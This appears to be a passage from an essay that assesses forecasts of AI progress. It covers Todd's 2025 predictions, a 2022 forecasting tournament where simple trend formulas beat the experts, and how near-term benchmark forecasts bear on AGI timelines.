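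Todd's broader argument, published in March 2025, has proved more accurate than his numerical forecasts. He predicted that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the models would all keep working until 2028, and so far they have. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

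Extending the recent trend would have beaten most of these forecasters, and there is some precedent for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. A formula that assumed no change also beat them, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. That formula would have done terribly on AI benchmarks. Extending a trend also requires choosing where it starts, which Todd and Cotra got wrong.

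The forecasts scored here were about benchmarks, revenue and other results due within a year or two, not about when AGI will arrive. People who underestimated progress on FrontierMath may also have predicted AGI too late, but only if they based that date on how fast they expected benchmarks to rise. In the AI Digest survey, respondents with early and late dates for high-level machine intelligence predicted 2025 about equally well. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who expect AGI to take decades can cite that as easily as people with short timelines can cite the maths results.
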